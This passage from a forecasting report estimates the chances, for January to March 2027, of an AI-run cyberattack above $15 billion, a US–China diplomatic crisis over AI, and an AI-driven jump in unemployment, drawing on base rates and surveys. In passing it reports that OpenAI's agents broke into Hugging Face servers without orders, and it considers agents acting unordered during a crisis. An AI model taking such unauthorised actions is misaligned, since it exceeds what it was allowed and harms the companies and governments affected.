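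The losses are also concentrated in a few early years. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* uses an earlier version of the list, in which 2003 and 2004 account for $187 billion of the $310 billion total. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* uses the same total to argue that NotPetya's losses were well below the average of $14.8 billion per catastrophe. The average drops to $9.4 billion without Sobig and Mydoom, the two events with the least believable figures. Four more recent attacks brought the total to $326 billion by 2024, according to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. Together they added only about $16 billion, so probably none of them passed the threshold alone.

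Laplace's rule, applied to the 112 quarters from 1998 to 2025, turns each reading of this record into a base rate:

| Reading of the record | Attacks above $15 billion | Chance per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the high figures for Klez, Sobig and Mydoom | 3 | 3.5% |
| Reject those, but accept the high figure for NotPetya | 1 | 1.8% |
| Reject all four | 0 | 0.9% |

Even if the top row is correct, no attack has exceeded $15 billion since 2004, which needs explaining. Halstead and Righetti think companies improved their security after the early worms. If so, the years of those worms are a poor guide to the present. Starting the count in 2005 gives 1.2% per quarter, so a base rate of 1% to 2% per quarter seems reasonable.

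Smaller attacks provide a rough check on the 1% to 2% estimate. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, a rate of about 13% a year. If attacks fifteen times as costly are fifteen times as rare, the rate of attacks costing over $15 billion is 0.9% a year, or 0.2% a quarter. This leaves out every other type of attack, and the assumption about rarity is a guess. But before any allowance for AI, it suggests that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

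### What forecasters expected in 2026

On 20 April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or a campaign of attacks would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 25%. If the risk is constant over the year, 14% is equivalent to 3.7% a quarter, which is two to four times the base rate. Concern about new AI systems explains part of that gap, but the forecasters had also looked at the three early worms as precedents. They might have started from a lower number if they had used more sceptical damage figures.

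The forecasters also estimated the 95th percentile of damage over the year, the amount they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Their combined estimate was $78 billion, and individual estimates ranged from $10 billion to $300 billion. Sempere also gives "a median of $100B", presumably the middle of the individual estimates, since the median damage can't be higher than the 95th percentile.

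Together, the two forecasts imply that an attack that passes $15 billion has more than a one-in-three chance of passing $78 billion (5 ÷ 14 = 36%). That would be larger than any past attack in Johansmeyer's data, including the inflated ones, so a 5% chance in a single year is a bold forecast. Such a large loss is still possible. Halstead and Righetti think that NotPetya could have cost around $100 billion if its makers had designed it to spread further, and they use $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today.

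In Sentinel's third forecast, its forecasters gave a 1.6% chance that, by 20 April 2027, a cyberattack would cause the S&P 500 to close at least 27% lower within ten trading days. The post gives the range of answers as 1% to 3.5% in one place and 1% to 3% in another. Since 1957, the index has fallen that much in ten trading days only once, in October 1987, which is a rate of about 1.4% a year for all causes combined. The forecast therefore puts the risk from cyberattacks alone at about the same level as the historical risk from all causes. NotPetya offers little support for this, because American shares set new records within three weeks of it. An attack that stopped payments between banks for several days would be a greater threat to the market, but no one has carried out such an attack on a large economy.

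Between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a broader question: how likely is AI to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? The median expert gives 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

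Multiplying the medians gives a 15.5% chance by the end of 2031 for experts and 17.5% for superforecasters, though the medians may come from different people. If the risk stays constant over time, that is 0.8% to 0.9% for the first quarter of 2027. This figure covers cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which forecasters mentioned most often, as well as military systems and transport accidents. An AI-related accident that killed 50 people would count even if it caused little financial damage. The panel's forecasts therefore imply that the chance of an AI-run cyberattack with $100 billion of damage is well below 0.8%.

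The same panel expects ordinary cybercrime to keep growing. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Year | Median expert forecast if AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Many of the forecasters expected AI-enabled deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to drive the increase. On these figures, American victims would report roughly $7 billion to $10 billion of losses in the first quarter of 2027. Those losses would come from a huge number of separate frauds, so they can't count toward the test question, which asks about one attack. Treating unrelated crimes as a single "AI crime wave" could easily lead someone to claim, wrongly, that the threshold is close.

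Halstead and Righetti asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms in a survey from July 2025 to January 2026. The answers imply that, without further progress in AI, the chance of a data-destroying worm that costs at least $10 billion in 2026 is about 12% for the median expert and 5% for the median superforecaster. Those figures rose to 41% and 15% when respondents assumed that anyone could download an AI model that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest part of the work within three months.

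Both groups thought such a model would roughly triple the risk, but they disagreed about how large the risk is. Even the superforecasters' lower figure is about 4% a quarter. Most respondents thought such a model was years away, with median dates of 2029 for superforecasters and 2031 for experts. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in

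They changed their view because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and called too dangerous to release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company at first gave access only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

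Banks and governments responded within days. The Bank of England told lawmakers that it was testing the risks AI poses to the financial system. German banks worked with the authorities to examine the risks from Mythos, and Dario Amodei met officials at the White House to discuss the model. In June the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two later models in the same family, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

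These responses show that people with access to confidential information took the risk seriously, but not how likely an attack is, because a central bank should test its defences against a 1% risk as well as a 30% one. The responses may also have lowered the risk. If no bank suffers a major attack by the spring, repairs made in April and May could be part of the reason, though outsiders will have as much trouble proving this as they had with the year 2000 computer fault.

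A head start for defenders also affects the timing. Halstead and Righetti estimate that 90% of users install a fix for widely used software within two weeks to three months of its release. A new model can help attackers immediately, so Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest in those first weeks and to fall as the fixes spread. On this view, the danger jumps whenever a much more capable model becomes available without safeguards. If an open model as capable as Mythos appears in January 2027, most of the dangerous period would fall inside the test window, but if it appears in late March, most of the damage would come too late to count.

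Some of the people Halstead and Righetti surveyed doubted that even four months would give defenders enough time. Others pointed out that safeguards mostly stop less skilled attackers, since a capable government can bypass them or steal the model.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into dozens of servers without orders. Until then, it was possible to doubt that AI agents would attack a real company unless someone told them to. The break-in shows that an attack can already satisfy half of the test question, the part about who runs it.

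The other half, damage above $15 billion, is much further away. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine. At that rate, damage to a hundred servers would cost $1.7 million, and an attack would have to hit almost 900,000 machines to pass $15 billion. Servers at an important company can be worth far more than an office computer, but not thousands of times more. The incident gives good reason to expect more break-ins by agents, but only weak reason to expect a record-breaking one soon.

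An attack on electricity supplies could cause as much damage with fewer machines. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American grid. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If the hazard were already high, we would expect to have seen some attacks of intermediate size, perhaps one that cut off a city's power for a day.

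Forecasters have been right so far to expect nothing on this scale. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely* whether people would blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen, but AI agents were much weaker then.

### How often states clash or recall ambassadors

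Armed clashes between states have become fairly common. From 2020 to 2025 there were about nine new outbreaks of fighting between two states that killed at least 25 people. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought twice, as did Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The others were between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. That averages about 1.5 a year, or about a 31% chance of at least one in any quarter. A forecaster who warns of "armed conflict between states by the spring" is therefore predicting a fairly common kind of event.

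The test question is about the United States and China, and the base rate for that pair is far lower. They fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and China shot down several American aircraft during the Vietnam War. Since they established full diplomatic relations in 1979, neither has deliberately attacked the other's forces. The closest case was in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. It is debatable whether that was force against China, and a similar dispute could arise if either country shot down an unmanned aircraft flown by AI.

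Ambassador recalls are almost as rare. China's recall of its ambassador from Washington in June 1995 is the only clear case between China and the United States since 1979. One case in 188 quarters is a rate of 0.5% per quarter, and Laplace's rule gives 1.1%. Including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council gives a larger reference class. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London in December 1998 over air strikes on Iraq, and from Washington again in March 2021 after President Biden agreed that Vladimir Putin was a killer. France recalled its ambassador from Washington in September 2021 over a submarine contract. Counting China's, there have been at least five recalls among the ten pairs of countries since 1992, or about 0.4% per pair per quarter. None of the five had a cyberattack as its main cause.

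The United States and China have also been through worse incidents without a recall. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Both times the two governments settled the matter through apologies and negotiation.

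### Three routes to a fast crisis

#### Blaming the wrong government

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. Twenty years later, a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea and left false clues that pointed to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

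AI could make such mistakes more likely. Anyone in the world can download a Chinese open model, so evidence that an attacker used one is weak evidence that China was responsible. Agents can also do more damage before investigators understand what is happening. But a mistake becomes dangerous only if a government acts on it quickly, and governments have usually taken their time:

| Attack | Time until a government publicly blamed someone |
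|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, November 2014 | 25 days |
| Albanian government systems, July 2022 | About 8 weeks |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About 8 months |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | 2 years and 8 months |

At the slower speeds, an attack in January would not lead to a recall by the end of March, but a delayed response to a 2026 attack could still fall inside the window.

Albania's break with Iran in September 2022 is the best evidence that a cyberattack can end diplomatic relations. Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack, cut ties over it and gave the Iranian embassy's staff 24 hours to leave. Cutting ties was more drastic than recalling an ambassador. But relations were already bad because Albania sheltered an Iranian opposition group. Albania also had little trade with Iran to lose, whereas the United States and China would give up much more by cutting ties with each other.

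Australia's reaction to an attack on the private health insurer Medibank was more typical. In October 2022 criminals stole the personal data of 9.7 million current and former customers, and later published some of their medical records. Australian police said within weeks that the criminals were in Russia. The government's main response was to sanction one Russian man, fifteen months after the theft. Although the stolen data was highly sensitive, Australia came nowhere near breaking off relations with Russia.

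#### An agent acts without orders

The Hugging Face agents attacked an American company, and OpenAI could explain what had happened. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation, because a government hiding a deliberate attack would give the same one.

In a close military parallel, an American spy plane flew off course into Soviet airspace on 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy the next day that the plane could easily have been taken for a bomber. It got home, and both leaders treated the flight as a mistake, but they were already trying hard to avoid a war.

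A stray agent is therefore most dangerous when relations are already very tense. In a normal week, both governments have good reason to accept an apology, and the company can hand over its logs as proof. During a blockade of Taiwan, officials might have only hours to judge whether a failure in their radar network was an accident or the start of an attack. The chance of a crisis starting this way in early 2027 is roughly the chance that a serious agent incident happens during an unrelated crisis, and both are uncommon. That chance would rise if companies ran many more agents with internet access, since each one could cause an accident.

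#### A strike to stop a rival's lead

The best-known argument about striking first comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It considers a state that is losing the race to superintelligence. A rival that gets there first could dominate that state if it keeps control of the technology, and everyone could suffer if it doesn't. The state that is behind therefore has a reason to sabotage its rival's project before it is finished.

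Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state that feels threatened by a rival's AI progress to begin with spying and hidden sabotage. It could then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to physical attacks on data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to rush ahead with AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

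Critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states threaten to retaliate if attacked, and a missile launch is easy to detect. With AI, states would threaten to attack first, in response to research that advances gradually and mostly in secret. A state that doesn't know when it will be too late may decide to act early to be safe. Sabotage may also cause little delay if the developer has copies of its model elsewhere, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war worse than the danger the bombing was meant to prevent. Hendrycks has replied that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact red lines, and that states will have these incentives whether or not anyone describes them.

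A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. A strike makes sense to a government only if:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the probability that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive lead, s is the probability that the strike prevents it, L is the loss from falling so far behind, and C is the harm from the strike, including retaliation. If p is 10% and s is 30%, L must be more than 33 times C. Almost no loss is that large when C could include nuclear war. If a leader believes that both probabilities are 80%, L needs to be only 1.6 times C.

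In early 2027, few governments would have good reason to use the second set of numbers, since even Chan and colleagues don't think that runaway progress has begun. But the calculation depends on what leaders believe, and they may believe an exaggerated claim by an AI company. Hidden sabotage also has much smaller downsides than an open attack, so it could make sense at lower probabilities. Neither side would be likely to announce the sabotage, so the test question would probably resolve "no".

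### The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel fits the second route best. An American official who learns that a company's agents have broken into a Chinese network could warn Beijing before investigators there find the intrusion. Beijing would be more likely to believe that warning than an explanation given after the discovery. The channel can also help when a government is about to blame the wrong attacker. It does little against a deliberate first strike, because a state planning one won't report it.

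The two countries' record with such channels is poor. After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador had trouble reaching senior Chinese officials for many hours. On the day the United States shot down the balloon in 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China declined. Chinese leaders have sometimes used silence in a crisis to show displeasure, and a new channel doesn't change that. Confirmation that both sides had used the AI channel during a real incident would be much better evidence than the agreement.

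In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check whether the other complies, but neither has an obvious reason to break the agreement.

### Estimates for January to March 2027

A base rate of about 1.3% per quarter is a reasonable starting point for the cyberattack question. Attackers have better tools than in any past year, so AI has probably at least doubled that rate, to about 3%. Sentinel's estimate of 3.7% is slightly higher.

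Most attacks of this size would not be "run largely by AI agents". A worm is still the most likely way to cause $15 billion of damage, and a worm that copies itself by fixed rules isn't an AI agent, even if AI helped to write it. A 30% chance that agents choose and carry out most of the steps in such an attack seems fair. For the attack to count, investigators would also have to establish that agents did this, and a public damage estimate would have to be high enough. Estimates of NotPetya's damage vary, so the damage condition could easily fail.

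| Cyberattack | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack does more than $15 billion of damage | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps, if it does | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Investigators and a public estimate confirm both in time | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The question resolves "yes" | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The final range is wide because the low end assumes all three figures are low and the high end assumes all three are high. A company that depends on its network should use the first row for planning, since it would lose as much whether or not an agent was in charge of the attack.

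Judging by the record, there is about a 1% chance that either country recalls its ambassador or uses force against the other. Taiwan, trade and accidents at sea are more familiar reasons for doing so than AI. If none of the five great-power recalls since 1992 was about AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one-in-seven chance that the next one will be. That estimate is probably too high, because the government could name another reason.

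| States | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or China recalls its ambassador or uses force against the other | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| It names an AI system or an AI-run attack as the reason, if it does | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| The question resolves "yes" | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

To justify an estimate above 1%, a forecaster would need evidence of a crisis that had already begun by New Year, such as a public accusation that one country's AI agents had damaged another's power supply or killed someone.

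## How soon AI could raise unemployment or shift output

The jobs question has a much better historical record than the questions on cyberattacks and states, because the US government has measured unemployment almost every month since January 1948. The answer is "yes" only if the unemployment rate is at least one percentage point higher in March 2027 than in December 2026. Self's *U.S. Unemployment Rate by President* lists the monthly rates up to September 2024, and the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026) continues them to March 2026. In these figures, the rate rose that much within three months during nine recessions and at no other time.

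| Recession | Largest three-month rise, in points | Usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | 1.4 | Companies cut orders to run down unsold stock |
| 1953–54 | 1.8 | Defence cuts after the Korean War, tight credit |
| 1957–58 | 1.6 | Higher interest rates, falling investment and exports |
| 1960–61 | 1.1 | Higher interest rates, a tighter federal budget |
| 1973–75 | 2.1 | Oil shock and inflation |
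| 1980 | 1.3 | Interest-rate rises to bring down inflation |
| 1981–82 | 1.0 | Interest-rate rises to bring down inflation |
| 2007–09 | 1.5 | Housing and banking crisis |
| 2020 | 11.2 | Covid-19 lockdowns |

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) gives the same main causes for the five recessions since 1973. None of the nine recessions began with a new technology. Many Americans blamed automation for the unemployment of the early 1960s, but the rate fell from 7.1% in May 1961 to 3.8% in February 1966 while automation continued. The recession most closely tied to technology, in 2001, followed the collapse of internet shares. Unemployment rose from 3.9% to 5.7% during that year, but never by more than 0.7 points in three months.

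Unemployment can rise sharply within weeks, as it did in spring 2020. The number of unemployed people rose by 17 million between February and April, compared with 5 million between September 2008 and May 2009, during the financial crisis. Within a few weeks in 2020, governments ordered businesses to close and customers avoided many of those that stayed open. Most of the people who lost their jobs expected their employers to call them back, and the unemployment rate was down to 8.4% by August. After the financial crisis, the rate didn't return to its September 2008 level until the middle of 2014. For AI to raise unemployment as fast as in 2020, employers across the economy would have to stop needing millions of workers in the same few weeks.

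The rate rose by at least a point in 12 of the 312 full calendar quarters up to March 2026, or 3.8%. First quarters look worse, with five cases in 78 years (1949, 1954, 1958, 1975 and 2009), or 6.4%, but that difference could easily be chance. It matters more whether unemployment was already rising when the quarter began:

| Unemployment rate in December | Number of years | Rose at least one point by March |
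|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 points above its lowest in the previous 12 months | 58 | 0 |
| At least 0.5 points above | 20 | 5 |

In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4%, at or near its lowest for a year, so this December will probably belong in the first row. With no cases in 58 years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1.7%. The true chance is above zero, because unemployment was also close to its low in January 2020, just before the lockdowns.

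### From a capable model to a lost job

Suppose an AI company releases a model in early January that can handle most insurance claims. Before buying it, an insurer has to check its security, agree a price and decide which customer records it may access. The insurer then has to redesign the work, which means connecting the model to the claims system, testing it on old cases and deciding which claims still need a person.

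The insurer also remains liable for the model's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The sum was small, but an insurer that wrongly rejects thousands of claims could face a large bill. It therefore has good reason to keep experienced staff until it trusts the model.

Notice periods add a further delay. US law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The BLS bases each month's unemployment rate on the week that includes the 12th, so people who lose their jobs in late March won't raise the March rate. A layoff that requires 60 days' notice can affect that rate only if the employer gives notice by early January. Small layoffs are exempt, and some companies pay wages in place of notice. Even so, any mass replacement of workers that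 shows up in the March rate would have to come mostly from projects that companies began in 2026, using existing models.

Companies can avoid the notice period by not replacing people who leave. If 30 of a call centre's 100 staff leave each year, about seven leave in a quarter, so the manager can cut staff by about 7% in three months without dismissing anyone. The people who would have got those seven jobs lose out, and many of them are young.

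### Who has lost work so far

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. By the summer of 2026, about 22% said yes, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that pace, the share would rise by only 1.5 points in a quarter. The share is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because the survey counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that automates a department.

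The best-known evidence that AI reduces employment is a Stanford University study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In 2025 they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update the gap was 19%, though they found no widespread displacement.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that complicate this finding. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. This suggests that something else, such as weaker demand, may have caused at least part of it. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable. Another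 study found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen.

Chen found slower wage growth in exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023. But wages had also grown more slowly there between 2015 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. After subtracting the earlier trend, Chen could not distinguish the remaining slowdown from chance. The comparison covers only 22 broad groups of occupations, so it could miss a real effect.

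Even if AI caused the whole gap in the Stanford data, the effect on total unemployment would be small. Suppose about three million people aged 22 to 25 would otherwise work in the most exposed occupations. A 19% reduction is 570,000 jobs. If all of those people stayed unemployed and kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 0.33 points higher. That averages 0.02 points a quarter over the fifteen quarters since ChatGPT's release, about 1/45 of the rise that the test question requires.

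In the latest national figures, American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (Hindustan Times, *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*, 2026). But layoffs were historically low. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) reports that job advertisements on the site Indeed were 7.9% above their level a year earlier, while 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Few people are losing jobs, but those without one are struggling to find work. AI could produce this pattern by reducing hiring, but so could employers' uncertainty about trade policy or interest rates.

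The unemployment rate can also miss job losses, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. According to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026), the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, which helps explain why unemployment fell even though employers cut jobs. If AI had discouraged people from looking for work, the number outside the labour force who said they wanted a job would probably have risen, but it fell by 547,000. Retirement and tighter immigration policy are more likely reasons for the smaller labour force.

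A similar worry a year earlier proved premature. CBS News' *Employers added 64,000 jobs in November* reported in December 2025 that unemployment had jumped to 4.6%, and quoted an economist who partly blamed AI for weak hiring. The government later revised the figure to 4.5%. Over the following year, the rate fell by half a percentage point while AI became much more capable.

#### Output

AI can change output before it changes employment. El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Employers were adding about 67,000 jobs a month, or 0.5% a year. The gap is consistent with AI letting each worker produce more. But some of the output came from building data centres, which adds to GDP even if nobody uses them, and growth often reaches 4% for a single quarter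 without any new technology. Economists would need several years of such figures, with investment in AI separated out, to be confident of the cause.

### What economists and AI workers expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. They asked for forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first without specifying a scenario and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, including the work of every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent.

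Economists on average gave the moderate or rapid case a 61.4% chance. Yet the median forecast in every group was for growth of about 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that government and private forecasters typically expect. The median forecasts also included a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, roughly what an ageing population would cause anyway. Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups.

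| | All cases together | If AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% (median in each group) | 3.5% (economists), around 4% (all experts) |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, now 62% | Small decline | 55% by 2050 |

The experts expected AI to cause about half of the fall to 55%, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. Spread evenly to 2050, that is roughly 100,000 jobs a quarter. If the losses all came within five years, they would be 500,000 a quarter, less than a third of the 1.7 million people needed to raise the unemployment rate by one point. Many of those who lost their jobs would also leave the labour force, so they would not count as unemployed.

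Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about 2050 was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would improve. Better benchmark scores would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement. Two economists could agree that a model can do a paralegal's work and still disagree about whether law firms would employ fewer paralegals or take on more cases.

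In his best-known warning about jobs, Dario Amodei was much more pessimistic, saying in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The rate was then a little over 4%, so a steady rise would have added about 0.3 percentage points a quarter to reach 10%, or about 0.8 to reach 20%. Both are below the test threshold, so a "no" in March would be weak evidence against him. But the rate has since fallen, and reaching 20% by May 2030 would now take a rise of more than one percentage point every quarter.

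### Could layoffs feed on themselves?

A slow start would matter less if job losses set off further job losses. Citrini Research's essay, which unsettled share prices in February, describes such a spiral:

1. Companies replace some workers with AI to cut costs.
2. Those workers have less income, so they spend less.
3. Other companies lose sales and come under pressure to cut costs.
4. They replace more workers with AI, and the cycle repeats.

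Cutting staff makes sense for each company, because its former staff are a tiny fraction of its customers, but it does harm when many companies do it at once.

Whether the spiral stops depends on two quantities: how much spending falls when income moves from workers to owners, and how strongly companies react to lost sales. Chen assumes that people spend 85 cents of each extra dollar of wages and 15 cents of each extra dollar of profit. If companies move $100 billion a year from wages to profits, workers spend $85 billion less and owners $15 billion more, so spending falls by $70 billion. Suppose that companies respond to every $100 of lost sales by replacing another $30 of wages:

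first round: $100 billion of wages  
second round: 0.3 × $70 billion = $21 billion  
third round: 0.3 × 0.7 × $21 billion = $4.4 billion  
all rounds: $100 billion ÷ (1 − 0.21) = about $127 billion

In this example, the spiral makes the loss about a quarter larger and then dies out. It would keep growing only if companies replaced more than $143 of wages for every $100 of lost sales. Chen acknowledges that owners probably spend 30 to 40 cents of each extra dollar, and at 35 cents the total is only $118 billion. The example leaves out the ordinary way a recession spreads, in which one person's spending cuts directly reduce someone else's income. It also leaves out the interest rate cuts and unemployment benefits that usually soften a recession.

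#### Chen's stress test

Chen's model adds new jobs that AI creates for people and a gradual spread of the technology. In its three possible outcomes, new tasks absorb displaced workers, the workers' share of income falls to a lower stable level, or that share collapses. If AI capability grows by 20% a year and governments do not respond, consumer spending in the model falls by 5% to 12% over ten years. A 12% fall is more than twice the fall in the financial crisis, but averages only about 0.3% a quarter. The effect is largest if AI replaces well-paid office workers, because the top fifth of earners account for roughly half to two thirds of consumer spending.

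Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, while about 14% of runs ended with demand more than 30% too low. The 14% depends on the range of inputs Chen chose, so it is not the chance of a crisis. Chen calls the work a stress test, not a forecast.

The model's arithmetic also raises a doubt. Chen gives a formula for how fast AI must improve before the spiral runs away. If AI creates no new tasks for people, the threshold is:

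f × (1 − b × m) ÷ (b × m)

Here m is the share of extra wages that people spend (0.85), b is how strongly weak sales push companies to automate (0.30), and f is how sensitive job displacement is to AI progress (0.15). Chen's values, shown in parentheses, give a threshold of about 44% a year, and new tasks would raise it further. Yet Chen describes a simulation with 40% annual growth as explosive, so the formula and simulation seem inconsistent. The meaning of 40% growth in "capability" is also unclear, since the length of task that AI can complete has recently grown about eightfold a year.

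To Chen's credit, the paper lists eleven predictions, each with an observation that would count against it:

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rises or wages stagnate in exposed office jobs | Those jobs have faster wage growth or lower unemployment than others through 2028 |
| Software firms that charge per user lose revenue | Existing customers' yearly spending stays above 110% of the previous year's, and per-user pricing survives |
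| Employers ask for higher qualifications for the same exposed jobs | They ask for lower ones |
| Spending falls mostly among high earners | It falls evenly, or mostly among low earners |
| Software companies owned by private equity default on loans, and funds are slow to admit losses | Defaults stay below past rates, and funds' valuations stay close to market prices, through 2028 |
| Money circulates more slowly while the economy grows | It circulates at the same speed or faster |
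| AI improves too fast for new tasks to keep up | Benchmark scores level off, or fewer than 20% of companies use AI, through 2028 |
| In exposed industries, prices fall less than wages | Prices fall more, so real incomes rise |
| New kinds of work appear too slowly | Jobs that complement AI absorb workers as fast as in past waves of automation |
| AI agents move payments away from cards to cheaper systems | Stablecoins, a type of digital currency, stay below 5% of card volume and card fees hold steady through 2028 |
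| Borrowers with excellent credit in technology cities fall behind on mortgages | They fall behind no more often than the national average |

The predictions about prices and new work matter most, since Chen says that the failure of either would probably rule out a crisis. Several of the others could come true for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, money has circulated more slowly since 1997, so a further slowdown would be poor evidence about AI. The Census figure of 22% is just above Chen's adoption threshold. Many of the tests run until the end of 2028, so one quarter without disruption can't show whether those predictions are right.

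#### Citadel Securities' reply

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal of Citrini's essay within days, summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Flight noted that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He also argued that if companies tried to automate office work very quickly, demand for chips and electricity would raise the cost of computing power, and companies would stop replacing people wherever AI became more expensive than a worker.

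His economic objection is that when AI lowers costs, it also lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income. Companies spend, invest or pay out their higher profits, and governments tax some of those profits. He says Citrini's scenario works only if wages collapse and nobody spends the income from capital. That claim is too strong, because in Chen's model the spiral can do serious damage even though owners spend 15 cents of each extra dollar. But the spiral weakens as owners spend more or businesses invest more.

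In the short run, lower prices also help less than Flight implies. A laid-off manager's mortgage payment stays the same when software gets cheaper, and companies may keep the savings as profit. Lichtenberg describes the Engels' pause, a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. New technology can therefore fail to raise wages for decades, but this harms workers gradually rather than causing a sudden collapse.

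For early 2027, Flight's evidence about pace matters more than his theory. In Citrini's scenario, unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028. To reach that level from 4% in November 2026, it would have to rise by about a point every quarter, starting now. If it hasn't risen at close to that rate by March, it will have to rise even faster later to match the scenario.

### Effects that could still arrive by March

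A hiring freeze is the fastest direct way AI could raise unemployment. American employers normally hire about five million people a month, and a similar number leave their jobs. If hiring fell by 10% and departures stayed the same, employment would fall by 500,000 a month, or 1.5 million in three months. That is close to the 1.7 million in the test question, even with no extra layoffs. In practice departures would fall too, because many people leave only when another employer hires them. A freeze would also have to spread well beyond the office jobs most exposed to AI. But companies can stop hiring before they have a working AI system, if they expect to have one soon.

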